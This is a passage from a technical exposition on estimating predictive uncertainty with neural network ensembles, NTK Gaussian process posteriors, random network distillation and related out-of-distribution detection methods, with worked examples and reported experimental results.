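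The gap between the NTKGP variance and that of a standard ensemble widens with depth, because the last layer's share of $\Theta$ shrinks. With ten layers of weights, the NTKGP variance far from the data can be about ten times the standard ensemble's.

The mean prediction of an infinite ensemble doesn't change, because $\delta$ averages to zero. In a small ensemble, some of the added noise remains. With five members, the average prediction at 60° has a standard deviation of 0.56 instead of 0.36. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* reports this effect in a toy problem and suggests training separate networks for the mean and the variance.

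### Noisy labels

So far every member fits the labels exactly, which is only appropriate if the labels contain no errors. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to sample the posterior of a linear model with noisy labels. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the coefficients have prior variance $\lambda$, draw coefficients $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise to each label to get $\tilde y_i$, and minimise

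$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2 .$$

Suppose there is one coefficient, one example at $x=1$ with label $y$, and $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$. The minimum is at $(\tilde y+\tilde\theta)/2$, which has mean $y/2$ and variance ½, the same as the posterior. If we add no noise to the label, the variance is only ¼.

An equivalent version adds a frozen random function to the model and penalises the size of the trainable coefficients. Osband et al. apply this "randomised prior" to neural networks, where the result is no longer an exact posterior sample. According to He et al., one reason is that the method ignores the difference between $K$ and $\Theta$, which they correct for with $\delta$.

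In the one-point example with $\sigma^2=0.1$, the NTKGP variance comes from three independent sources:

| Source | At the training point | At 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Initial function $f_0$ | 0.002 | 0.655 |
| Noise added to the label | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| Added function $\delta$ | 0.002 | 0.902 |
| Total | 0.095 | 1.577 |

Near the data, almost all of the variance comes from the label noise, while $\delta$ matters mainly further away. An ensemble with the penalty but without noisy labels or $\delta$ has a variance of 0.002 at the training point, about 40 times too small for this posterior. When noise is modelled, repeated examples also lower the variance: ten copies of the training example, each with its own label error, would reduce the NTKGP variance there from 0.095 to 0.010.

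The strength of the penalty sets the assumed noise level. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2+\beta\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

gives a posterior mean with noise variance $\sigma^2=N\beta$. For 100 examples and $\beta=0.001$, this is 0.1. If the dataset grows to 10,000 examples and $\beta$ stays the same, the assumed noise variance rises to 10, so $\beta$ should shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

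These results rely on the network staying close to its linearised version despite the penalty. He et al. assumed this, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved it in 2025. The usual proof requires the training error to vanish, which the penalty prevents, so they show instead that the gradient of the penalised loss decays exponentially. Unlike this penalty, ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and they cite an analysis by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari in which it eventually drives a wide network's output to zero everywhere.

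The penalty corrects the mean, but the variance over initialisations still mixes $K$ and $\Theta$, so a penalised standard ensemble is no closer to being a posterior. The 2024 paper therefore calculates the NTKGP variance without using disagreement between seeds. It trains extra centred networks with the leading eigenvectors of $\Theta(X,X)$ as labels, and combines their predictions to estimate how much the data reduce the variance. Leaving out the remaining eigenvectors and a small noise term can only overstate the variance. On a one-dimensional regression problem, five such networks came close to the exact posterior. However, the experiment used a full decomposition of the gradient matrix, which is infeasible for large problems.

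### Experiments with Bayesian deep ensembles

He et al. first trained 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 512 units, on 20 noisy points from $y=x\sin x$, grouped in two clusters. The ensemble's variance matched that of the exact NTKGP posterior. Standard ensembles, randomised priors and the last-layer posterior all gave narrower bands, which were overconfident away from the clusters. The construction therefore works at realistic widths, at least on this small problem.

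The second test used flight delays from 2008 in chronological order. Ensembles of five networks trained on the first 700,000 flights and predicted delays for five later blocks of 100,000. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which penalises both wrong predictions and variances that are too large or too small. The Bayesian ensembles scored slightly worse than standard ones when the test flights directly followed the training flights, but their scores worsened less as conditions changed. Across all five blocks combined, they also had lower errors among their most confident predictions.

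In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer was surprised that a valid posterior would give worse results when there was no time shift. But a valid posterior can predict poorly if its prior doesn't suit the data, and flight delays may not resemble a random function with covariance $\Theta$. Another reviewer noted that the networks learned the noise level during training, whereas the Bayesian interpretation requires it to be fixed.

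The clearest gain came on images. He and his co-authors trained ensembles of ten small networks to classify MNIST digits by regression, then tested them on a mixture of digits and NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They counted every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, the Bayesian ensembles had over 15 percent lower error than standard ensembles and randomised priors. On digits alone, their error was about 0.2 percent higher. Lower confidence on all inputs, which would also leave fewer letters above the threshold, is unlikely to explain the whole gain because the researchers calibrated each ensemble on held-out digits.

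When convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN house numbers, the methods showed no clear difference in error at a given confidence. The Bayesian ensembles and one version of randomised priors were the most accurate on CIFAR-10. This experiment tuned the target scale separately for each method. In a variant that used the same scale for every method, the Bayesian ensembles were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 but better on the mixture of CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

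The target scale matters because it sets the size of the labels relative to the prior. Multiplying the labels by $\kappa$ and dividing the predictions by $\kappa$ is equivalent to using the prior covariance $\Theta/\kappa^2$. Without label noise, any multiple of $\Theta$ gives the same mean and a valid posterior. Requiring a Bayesian posterior therefore fixes the relative variances across inputs but not their overall size. In the one-point example, a prior covariance of $\Theta/4$ gives a variance of 0.389 at 60°, below the standard ensemble's 0.648, so the ordering of the variances depends on choosing $\Theta$ itself.

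### When more variance helps

A NeurIPS reviewer asked about the practical benefit of a posterior interpretation. Bobby He and his co-authors acknowledge that more cautious predictions are not always better, because real models are always misspecified. They expect an advantage when standard ensembles are likely to be overconfident, for example when the test data differ from the training data.

Negative log-likelihood favours cautious forecasts in such cases because it penalises underestimating the variance more than overestimating it by the same factor. If the errors have variance $s^2$ and the forecast has variance $v$, the average score is $\tfrac12\ln v+s^2/(2v)$ plus a constant. Compared with the correct variance, a variance ten times too large worsens the score by 0.70, while one ten times too small worsens it by 3.35. So when a shift makes errors much larger, almost any method that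 inflates the variance will score better. Comparing the Bayesian ensembles on flight delays with a standard ensemble whose variance is multiplied by a constant would help show whether $\delta$ adds the extra variance at the right inputs.

Extra variance also helps exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Osband et al. used a grid in which each step towards the goal carries a small penalty and only one of $2^N$ possible strategies earns a reward. An ensemble trained only on unrewarded attempts may learn to predict no reward anywhere, which gives the program no reason to explore. With a frozen random function added to each of the 20 members, some member usually predicts a high reward in an unvisited state, and the program goes there when it follows that member. This ensemble solved problems up to $N=60$, and its learning time grew roughly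 as $N^3$. Ensembles without the added functions did not scale to large problems. For exploration, the members' disagreement has to be large enough to outweigh the penalties, but it doesn't have to be an accurate posterior.

AUROC for OOD detection depends only on the order of the variances. In the one-point example, the NTKGP and standard variances rank inputs of equal norm almost identically, but they can rank inputs of different norms differently. For example, the standard ensemble's variance is 0.23 for an input of norm 1 at 30° from the training point and 0.30 for an input of norm 0.55 directly opposite it. The NTKGP variances are 0.72 and 0.61, so the order is reversed. It isn't obvious which order is better. He et al. report errors by confidence and histograms of entropy but no AUROC, so their experiments don't settle whether $\delta$ improves the ranking.

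Even the wider NTKGP posterior can be far too narrow. In the earlier example with four training points around the origin, the standard deviation at distance 10, halfway between two training directions, rises from 3.3 to 7.0 under this posterior. The ensemble mean already predicts the linear labels exactly, so the extra width is unnecessary there. For the squared-distance labels, the error is 91, which is still 13 standard deviations.

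## Estimating ensemble variance without an ensemble

An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, and five forward passes for every new input. But at infinite width, the variance it estimates depends only on the architecture and the training inputs. Calculating this variance directly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, which is impractical for large datasets, but a single extra network can learn it by gradient descent.

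### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks with the same architecture and different random weights. The target $g$ keeps its initial weights. The predictor $u$ learns to copy the target's outputs at the training inputs, and the squared error $(u(x)-g(x))^2$ is the novelty score. The method needs no labels. Burda and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to steer reinforcement learning towards unvisited states.

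The error is close to zero at the training inputs, but it was long unclear what it measures elsewhere. Zanger and colleagues settled this for infinitely wide networks in February 2026. The predictor is an ordinary wide network with the labels $g(X)$, so training ends at

$$u(x) = u_0(x) + Q(x)\big(g(X)-u_0(X)\big).$$

Subtracting $g(x)$ and writing $e_0 = u_0 - g$ for the initial error gives

$$u(x)-g(x) = e_0(x) - Q(x)\,e_0(X).$$

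This has the same form as what remains of an ensemble member's initial function, with $e_0$ in place of $f_0$. The functions $u_0$ and $g$ are independent and both have covariance $K$, so $e_0$ has covariance $2K$. The expected squared error is therefore $2V(x)$, twice the variance of a standard ensemble.

The paper's first statement of the result omits the factor of two and equates the two quantities, but the proof divides by two. The later theorem for networks with several outputs includes the factor. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of inputs.

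This holds because the error equals the gap between two trained ensemble members whose initial functions are $u_0$ and $g$. In the earlier example with two networks and one training point, networks A and B started at 0.60 and −0.50 for the input at 60°, and differed by 0.44 after training. If B is a frozen target instead, A learns to output −1.00 at the training point and ends at −0.06 at 60°. B still outputs −0.50 there, so the error is again 0.44. The gap between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw.

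RND also shares the ensemble's blind spots, such as the training ray in ReLU networks without biases.

### Heads, members and sampling error

A single squared error is a poor estimate of the expected squared error. It can be small by chance even at a very unfamiliar input, and about 8 percent of the time it is less than a hundredth of the expected value. In practice, both networks have $K$ outputs, or heads, and the score is the squared error averaged over them. At infinite width the heads are independent, so one trained network gives $K$ independent errors.

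Half the average squared error then follows a scaled chi-squared distribution:

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2 \;\sim\; \frac{V(x)}{K}\,\chi^2_K ,$$

where $\chi^2_K$ is the distribution of a sum of $K$ squared independent standard normal variables. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the sample variance with division by $M-1$ follows the same law with $K=M-1$. An ensemble has to estimate its own mean, which uses up one member's worth of information. RND errors have a known mean of zero, so $K$ heads are as informative as $K+1$ members.

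The distribution also shows how noisy a small ensemble's variance is. The last column below gives the chance of ranking two inputs in the wrong order when one has twice the true variance of the other and their outputs are uncorrelated.

| Ensemble members | RND heads | Typical error of the variance | 95% range of estimate ÷ true variance | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 0.03 to 3.7 | 33% |
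| 5 | 4 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 | 16% |
| 15 | 14 | 38% | 0.40 to 1.9 | 10% |
| 257 | 256 | 9% | 0.83 to 1.18 | almost never |

If the true prediction variance were exactly twice as high on every OOD input as on every familiar one, an infinite ensemble would have an AUROC of 1, but an ensemble of five would reach only about 0.74 and one of ten about 0.84. So a mediocre AUROC from a small ensemble may reflect sampling error rather than a true variance that separates the inputs poorly.

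A small ensemble gives a classifier a more accurate variance estimate if the score sums the variances of several outputs. With ten independent outputs of equal variance, five members provide 40 degrees of freedom instead of four, and the typical relative error falls from 71 to 22 percent. Outputs that share learned features are probably correlated, which would make the reduction smaller.

### RND at finite width

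Zanger and colleagues tested the equivalence on a small regression problem with ten training inputs and 5,000 test inputs, drawn from a three-dimensional normal distribution. They compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the errors of one RND model with 512 heads. As the networks widened, the average squared difference between the two scores fell steeply and their correlation across test inputs rose. Some difference has to remain, because an estimate from 512 networks or heads is typically off by about 6 percent.

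The experiment confirms the derivation, but in a much simpler setting than image detection. The networks had two layers, the data were synthetic, and every training step used all ten examples. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens when networks learn features, which could make the heads depend on one another.

Even without feature learning, RND and ensembles differ at finite width. Let $\hat Q$ be the coefficients from the predictor's own kernel. With linearised training, half the expected squared error is

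$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_0(x)-\hat Q(x)u_0(X))^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-\hat Q(x)g(X))^2\big].$$

The first expectation is the part of a standard ensemble's variance that comes from the initial functions. The second is larger than the first in the cases examined so far, because the predictor's kernel is unrelated to the target's features. The task's labels $Y$ appear nowhere, so RND reproduces function noise but not the kernel noise that depends on the labels, and it omits the variance of a centred ensemble entirely.

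In the small CIFAR-10 networks of Kobayashi and colleagues, the remainder of the initial functions had a variance of about 0.3 with each network's own kernel and 1.3 with a shared one. If the same figures apply to RND, half its squared error would average about 0.8, twice the full ensemble's 0.400. More heads wouldn't remove this difference, because all heads share one predictor and so one draw of the random kernel.

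### A target that gives posterior samples

The target can be a function other than an ordinary random network. For any target, the trained error depends only on the covariance of the initial error and the kernel that governs training. Zanger and colleagues choose a target that makes the two match. They use the function $\delta$ from Bayesian deep ensembles, which gives the initial error a covariance of $\Theta$.

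After training, the error at $x$ is a draw from the NTKGP posterior minus its mean, this time without a factor of two. For the input at 60° in the one-point ReLU example, the expected squared error rises from 1.296 to 1.556. Adding the error of a randomly chosen head to the output of a separate network that estimates the posterior mean gives a sample of the complete prediction. Using the same head for all inputs gives one consistent function, which suits exploration methods that act on a sampled function.

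A model with $K$ heads gives at most $K$ independent samples. It needs one predictor and one mean network instead of $K$ trained ensemble members, but evaluating the targets requires a derivative calculation for each new input. The numerical test used the same toy data and showed the same convergence with width. Zanger and colleagues report no OOD detection results for this version.

### Learning the variance as a regression target

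RND still estimates the variance from random draws. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, train a network to predict it directly. They start from the NTKGP variance, which we can write as

$$\Theta(x,x)-Q(x)\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The subtracted term equals the output at $x$ of a wide network that starts with zero output and is trained with $\Theta(x_i,x)$, the kernel similarity between $x_i$ and $x$, as the label for each training input $x_i$. In the one-point example, the test input at 60° has similarity 0.942 to the training point. A network trained on that label outputs $0.471\times0.942=0.444$ at the test input, which gives the correct variance, $2-0.444=1.556$.

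This would require a new training run for every test input. Contextual similarity distillation (CSD) therefore gives the network a second input, the context $c$, and trains one function

$$s(x,c)=\varphi(x)\cdot\psi(c)$$

to match $\Theta(x_i,c)$ for many pairs of training inputs and contexts. The vectors $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the outputs of two trainable networks. At test time, both arguments are the new input, and the score is $\Theta(x,x)-s(x,x)$. The contexts need no labels, so they can be the training inputs themselves, altered copies of them, or unlabelled images from elsewhere.

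CSD works only if $s$ fails to match the kernel on unfamiliar inputs. If $s$ had learned the kernel for all pairs, it would return $\Theta(x,x)$ and the estimated variance would be zero everywhere. Unfamiliar images may therefore appear in training as contexts, but never as the first input. The calculation is exact only if training on one context doesn't affect the predictions for another, but such a network couldn't generalise to new contexts. CSD therefore gives up some accuracy so that it can score new inputs.

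The version that Zanger and colleagues test also replaces $\Theta$ with its last-layer part, computed from the features of one frozen random network. At infinite width, that part is the NNGP kernel $K$. If $s$ still learns according to $\Theta$, the score becomes $K(x,x)-Q(x)K(X,x)$. In the one-point example at 60°, this is 0.713, compared with 0.648 for a standard ensemble and 1.556 for the NTKGP posterior. The score is therefore close to ordinary function noise there, even though its derivation starts from the Bayesian variance. CSD doesn't use the task's labels, so it also leaves out the kernel noise that depends on them.

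### Detection with RND and CSD

For their OOD tests, Zanger and colleagues used residual networks and four sets of small greyscale images. Each set in turn was the familiar one. The OOD images came from the other three and from a distorted version of the familiar set, with changes to brightness and contrast and with blanked-out patches. The table gives the average AUROC over ten seeds:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | NotMNIST | KMNIST | Average |
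|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 0.919 | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.940 |
| RND | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| CSD, training images as contexts | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| CSD, altered training images | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| CSD, unlabelled OOD images | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

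RND and the ensemble of 15 perform about equally well, each doing better on two of the four datasets. The last two rows aren't a fair comparison with ensembles. One version of CSD used unlabelled images from the test distribution, and the other used training images with random changes to brightness and contrast, which were also among the distortions in one of the OOD sets.

The plain version of CSD had no such help and still beat the ensemble of 15 on every dataset. Its lead was largest on Fashion-MNIST, at 0.043, and between 0.015 and 0.030 on the other three datasets. Tuning may have contributed to this lead, because Zanger and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC with Fashion-MNIST as the familiar set, and RND and CSD had a second learning rate to tune.

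Sampling error explains little of CSD's advantage. Going from 3 to 15 members raised the ensemble's average by 0.017. If the loss from using only $M$ members is proportional to $1/(M-1)$, an infinite ensemble would gain only about another 0.003. Most of CSD's advantage must then come from how it differs from ensemble variance. The result supports CSD as a detector, but is weak evidence that it approximates an ensemble accurately.

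Both methods add a trained network and a frozen one to the classifier, and the frozen one needs a forward pass for every input. Neither method provides the accuracy gain that an ensemble gets from averaging. The ensemble of 15 classified 97.2 percent of familiar images correctly, compared with 96.2 percent for the classifier used with RND and 96.3 percent for the one used with CSD. Zanger and colleagues give no running times.

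In a maze game where the only reward is at the goal, CSD was the only method to find the goal in all three versions of the maze with all ten seeds. RND had the next best results.

### Variance from one trained network's kernel

RND and CSD learn from networks with random weights, while other methods use the kernel of the trained network. For example, NUQLS, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, linearises the network around its trained weights and makes several copies. It then adds independent normal noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each copy's weights and trains the copies on the original data.

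Training removes the part of the noise that changes the outputs at the training inputs and leaves the rest. With squared error, the variance of the copies' predictions is

$$\tau^2\big(\hat\Theta(x,x)-\hat\Theta(x,X)\,\hat\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\hat\Theta(X,x)\big),$$

where $\hat\Theta$ is now the kernel of the trained network. This is the NTKGP formula with a learned kernel. For regression, we can choose $\tau$ on held-out data without retraining, because it only scales the variance. With cross-entropy, the link to a Gaussian process no longer holds exactly.

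The copies start close to a solution, so they train quickly. The training times and AUROC below are for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The AUROC uses the entropy of the averaged class probabilities as the score, not the variance.

| Training data | Single network | Deep ensemble | NUQLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AUROC | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| MNIST, seconds | 257 | 2,845 | 106 extra |
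| Fashion-MNIST, AUROC | 0.840 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Fashion-MNIST, seconds | 158 | 1,587 | 89 extra |

NUQLS used a sixth to an eighth of the ensemble's compute, including training the original network, and detected OOD images about as well or better. But its AUROC on MNIST had a standard deviation of 0.026 across five seeds, compared with 0.009 for ensembles. All copies share the kernel of one trained network, so NUQLS doesn't average over differences between kernels. Its randomness comes from noise in the weights and doesn't reproduce the initial functions or kernel noise of an ordinary ensemble.

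The variance itself gave mixed results. For LeNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, the summed variance of the raw outputs separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.95. For a fully connected network with 15,000 weights trained on MNIST, the AUROC was only 0.67 against clothing and 0.79 against Japanese characters.

A shortage of weights may explain the weak results. The formula assumes at least as many weights as training outputs, and the full MNIST training set has 60,000 images with ten outputs each. A network with 15,000 weights can't have 600,000 independent gradients. If the training gradients span all the weights, fitting the data completely removes all the noise and leaves zero variance everywhere. Variance then remains only if the copies stop training early. This fits the paper's finding that OOD detection improved, up to a point, when the copies fitted the training data less closely.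 But LeNet did well with only 40,000 weights, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

*AdaptNTK* computes the variance from the gradients of one trained network, without training other copies. Without label noise, the score is the squared distance between the gradient at the new input and the nearest combination of training gradients. The full calculation would need a matrix with a row for every weight, so the method first compresses each gradient with a random projection. In tests on models of atomic forces, compressing each gradient to 128 numbers worked about as well as keeping 2,048.

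On held-out molecular configurations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the force error, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble of three. A round of choosing new training examples took 2,423 seconds with the score and 6,225 with the ensemble. An ensemble of three is a weak baseline because its variance estimate has a large sampling error. The experiments cover only gas-phase molecules and include no AUROC for OOD detection.

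The score doesn't depend on labels, so AdaptNTK can also update it as soon as it selects an example, before anyone has computed the correct forces. Similar candidates then lose most of their variance, so the method avoids choosing near-duplicates. After 1,000 examples, the force error was about 1.2 kilocalories per mole per ångström with these updates and about 3 without them.

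## When disagreement does not track unfamiliarity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) argue in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that ensemble variance mostly measures how much a prediction would change if the network were wider, and that this is not uncertainty in any usual sense.

### Variance as the effect of extra width

Their argument concerns random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights keep their random initial values:

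$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{i=1}^h a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Training changes only the output weights $a_i$, which start at zero. With more units than training examples, gradient descent finds the smallest output weights that fit all the labels. As $h$ grows, the prediction approaches $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, where $K$ is the average product of a feature's values at two inputs.

Dern and colleagues show that averaging infinitely many members of finite width gives the same prediction as one infinitely wide model. The ensemble variance is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. In the ReLU example with one training point and label 1, the infinitely wide model predicts 0.61 for an input of norm 1 at 60°. The predictions of members with 200 units typically differ from this value by 0.07, so their variance is about 0.0055. With infinitely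 many units, the variance would be zero, even though the members would be trained on the same data.

The paper states that the equality is exact for a wide class of features, including smooth approximations of the ReLU, but for ReLU-like units it is only approximate. At 90°, the members' mean prediction is about $0.64/h$ higher than the infinitely wide model's. With $h = 200$ units, this shift is 0.003, compared with a standard deviation of 0.063 between members, so it barely affects the interpretation.

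### Gaussian features and ReLU features

In one special case, the variance also has a Bayesian meaning. Suppose each random feature's values at the training and test inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. With $N$ training examples, the variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = v(x)\;\frac{Y^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}Y}{h-N-1},$$

where $v(x)$ is again the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, here with kernel $K$. The fraction is the same for every test input. Labels and width therefore change the size of the variance but not the ranking of inputs, and the ensemble has the same AUROC as the Gaussian process.

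To see why, we can split each feature's value at $x$ into a part that we can reconstruct from its values at the training inputs and a remainder with variance $v(x)$. Weighted by the trained output weights, the reconstructed parts add up to the infinitely wide model's prediction, and the remainders add up to the member's deviation from it. Gaussian remainders are independent of the output weights, so the deviation's variance is a product of two factors.

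ReLU features break this independence. In the bias-free network with one training point, every member again predicts exactly 0 at the opposite point, although the posterior variance is at its maximum there. The delta method gives the variance at other angles:

| Angle | Random-feature ensemble $\times\,h/(y^2r^2)$ | Gaussian process posterior $/\,r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 60° | 1.11 | 0.63 |
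| 90° | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 120° | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.00 |

The two columns would agree in a wide network with Gaussian features. With ReLU features, however, the ensemble's predictions vary less for an input at 120° than for one at 30°, so using variance to measure unfamiliarity makes the input at 120° appear more familiar.

The problem also occurs in networks with biases. Dern and colleagues fitted 20,000 models with biases, each with 200 ReLU features, to six points on a line. The ensemble variance and the posterior variance differed substantially across the input range. They also constructed two test inputs with equal posterior variance whose ensemble variances differ by a factor of 16/9.

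### Members that start from random functions

In this theory, all members start from the zero function, so the ensemble is centred and contains only kernel noise. The paper doesn't consider members with random initial functions, but the formulas for function noise suggest that its conclusion doesn't apply to them.

Suppose the output weights start as standard normal draws instead of zeros. With Gaussian features, the variance becomes

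$$v(x)\left[\frac{h-N}{h}+\frac{Y^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}Y}{h-N-1}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the random initial functions. With six training points, 200 features and $Y^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}Y=6$, the first term is 0.97 and the second is 0.03. As the network gets wider, the second term approaches 0, but the first approaches 1.

Very wide ReLU ensembles have the same limit, so the variance at the point opposite the training point rises from 0 to 1. Ordinary ensembles, which train all their layers, also keep their function noise at any width.

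Dern and colleagues' objection still applies when function noise is weak or absent, as in centred ensembles and wide networks with mean-field scaling. It also applies when labels are large enough for kernel noise to dominate.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Ordinary networks do start from random functions, so experiments on them are a better test of the objection. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, trained ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five members each. They measured the uncertainty of a forecast $p$ as $U(p)=1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero if one class gets all the probability. For the averaged forecast $\bar p$, this splits exactly into

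$$U(\bar p)=\sum_c \mathrm{Var}[p_c]+\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m).$$

The first term is the ensemble variance, and the second is the average uncertainty of the single networks.

The variance was higher on images from other sources than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average, the variance was nearly the same for both groups, with differences that were either a few percentage points or statistically insignificant.

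Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the ensemble variance is 0.05 on images that a single network classifies with low confidence and 0.002 on the rest. If 10 percent of familiar images and 40 percent of shifted images are low-confidence, the average variance is 0.007 on familiar images and 0.021 on shifted ones. The ensemble variance triples, but the increase in a single network's low-confidence predictions would have revealed the same shift.

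This result means that a score that needs less compute may contain much the same information as the variance, not that the variance is a bad OOD score. The shifts were fairly mild, because the images still belonged to the trained classes. They came from new versions of the test sets, from another collection of photographs or from artificial corruptions such as blur. In tests by Hofman and colleagues, however, ensembles beat a single network by a wide margin on clearly foreign images.

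Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide. The ensemble and the wide network both had a Brier score (the squared error of the class probabilities) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were correlated across images, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured against the same network's errors. But in the control comparisons, the improvements from two separate ensembles were no more alike than those from the ensemble and the wide network. The average improvement from ensembling equals the ensemble variance, so the variance also indicated where a larger network would help.

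Function noise alone would not produce this match. Averaging four members reduces the function noise to a quarter, but a single network four times as wide keeps all of it. The wide network could make up for this by reducing errors that all the small networks share, but then it should have improved on different images from those the ensemble improved on. Much of the disagreement in these classifiers therefore seems to be the kind that extra width removes, as Dern and colleagues argue.

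An experiment by Dern and colleagues with ordinary ReLU networks gives some evidence for the opposite view. On 12,000 California house prices, the errors of two large ensembles were more similar than those of two single large networks, or those of an ensemble and a single large network. Under the random-feature theory, a single network with as many parameters as an ensemble should vary about as little as the ensemble does. Dern and colleagues suspect that the large networks were unstable to train. Function noise would also produce this result, since averaging reduces it and widening doesn't. Subtracting the large network's initial function during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

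### Exact Bayesian variance can also miss novelty

Even if the variance were an exact posterior variance, it could still be low on unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose we know that the true function is one of two candidates that differ at every input. We can soon tell from the data which one it is, and the uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the training set.

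In a Gaussian process, the inputs that keep a high variance after training depend on the prior, specifically its kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2}$ gives every input the same variance before training, and each training example lowers it only within a distance of roughly $l$. The posterior variance is then approximately a constant minus an estimate of the density of training data near the input, which makes it well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

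The ReLU kernel has neither property. Its initial variance grows with the norm of the input, and its similarity values don't follow the distance between inputs, as the blind spot along the training ray shows. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the difference between the RBF and ReLU kernels with 50 training points on two concentric rings. The RBF kernel gives high variance in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU kernel doesn't. Finite-width networks, which they sampled with a slow but accurate Bayesian method, behaved much like their infinite-width counterparts.

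These calculations give the posterior of last-layer training. In the one-point example, function noise was close to that posterior, so the argument probably applies to deep ensembles too.

On images, however, the RBF kernel lost its advantage. D'Angelo and Henning used exact Gaussian process regression to distinguish two handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per task, and averaged the results over five pairs of digits. The OOD images were the other eight digits or pictures of clothing:

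| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $l=1$ | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $l=5$ | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $l=10$ | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error-function network | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Cosine network, large weights | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

On other digits, the kernels differ by at most 0.011, except for the RBF kernel with the shortest length scale. On clothing, the ReLU kernel beats all three RBF kernels.

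The RBF kernel depends on pixel-by-pixel distance, and some foreign images are closer to the training digits than some genuine test digits are. A length scale $l$ short enough to flag those foreign images therefore also flags those test digits, and one long enough to accept the digits misses the foreign images.

A kernel without a theoretical justification can still work well on one pair of datasets, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on another, as the below-chance AUROC of a shared-kernel ensemble on house numbers showed. D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating low-variance inputs and checking whether they resemble the training data, which requires no OOD dataset. With the ReLU kernel, the lowest-variance points on two-dimensional slices through image space barely looked like digits.

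They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with OOD detection. On noisy samples of a sine wave, a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But it also gave low variance far outside the range of the data, because the kernel encodes the assumption that the pattern repeats there. If that assumption is right, the low variance is justified, even though the inputs are unlike any in the training set. In this case a detector of unfamiliar inputs should give a high score and a measure of likely error should give a low one, so a single variance can't serve as both.

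Giving a neural network a better prior is difficult in practice. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) describes a method that fits a network's distribution over functions to a chosen Gaussian process. The method worked better for OOD detection than a prior on the weights. But it compares the network's distribution with the Gaussian process only at selected measurement points, and on images the choice of these points strongly affected the results. D'Angelo and Henning had already warned that choosing such points in advance resembles training on OOD data.

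### Different seeds and different training data

A confidence interval should also reflect how the prediction would change with another training set. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* separates this data variance from the seed variance. If $\bar f_M$ is the average prediction of $M$ members and $\mu_\infty$ is that of infinitely many, then

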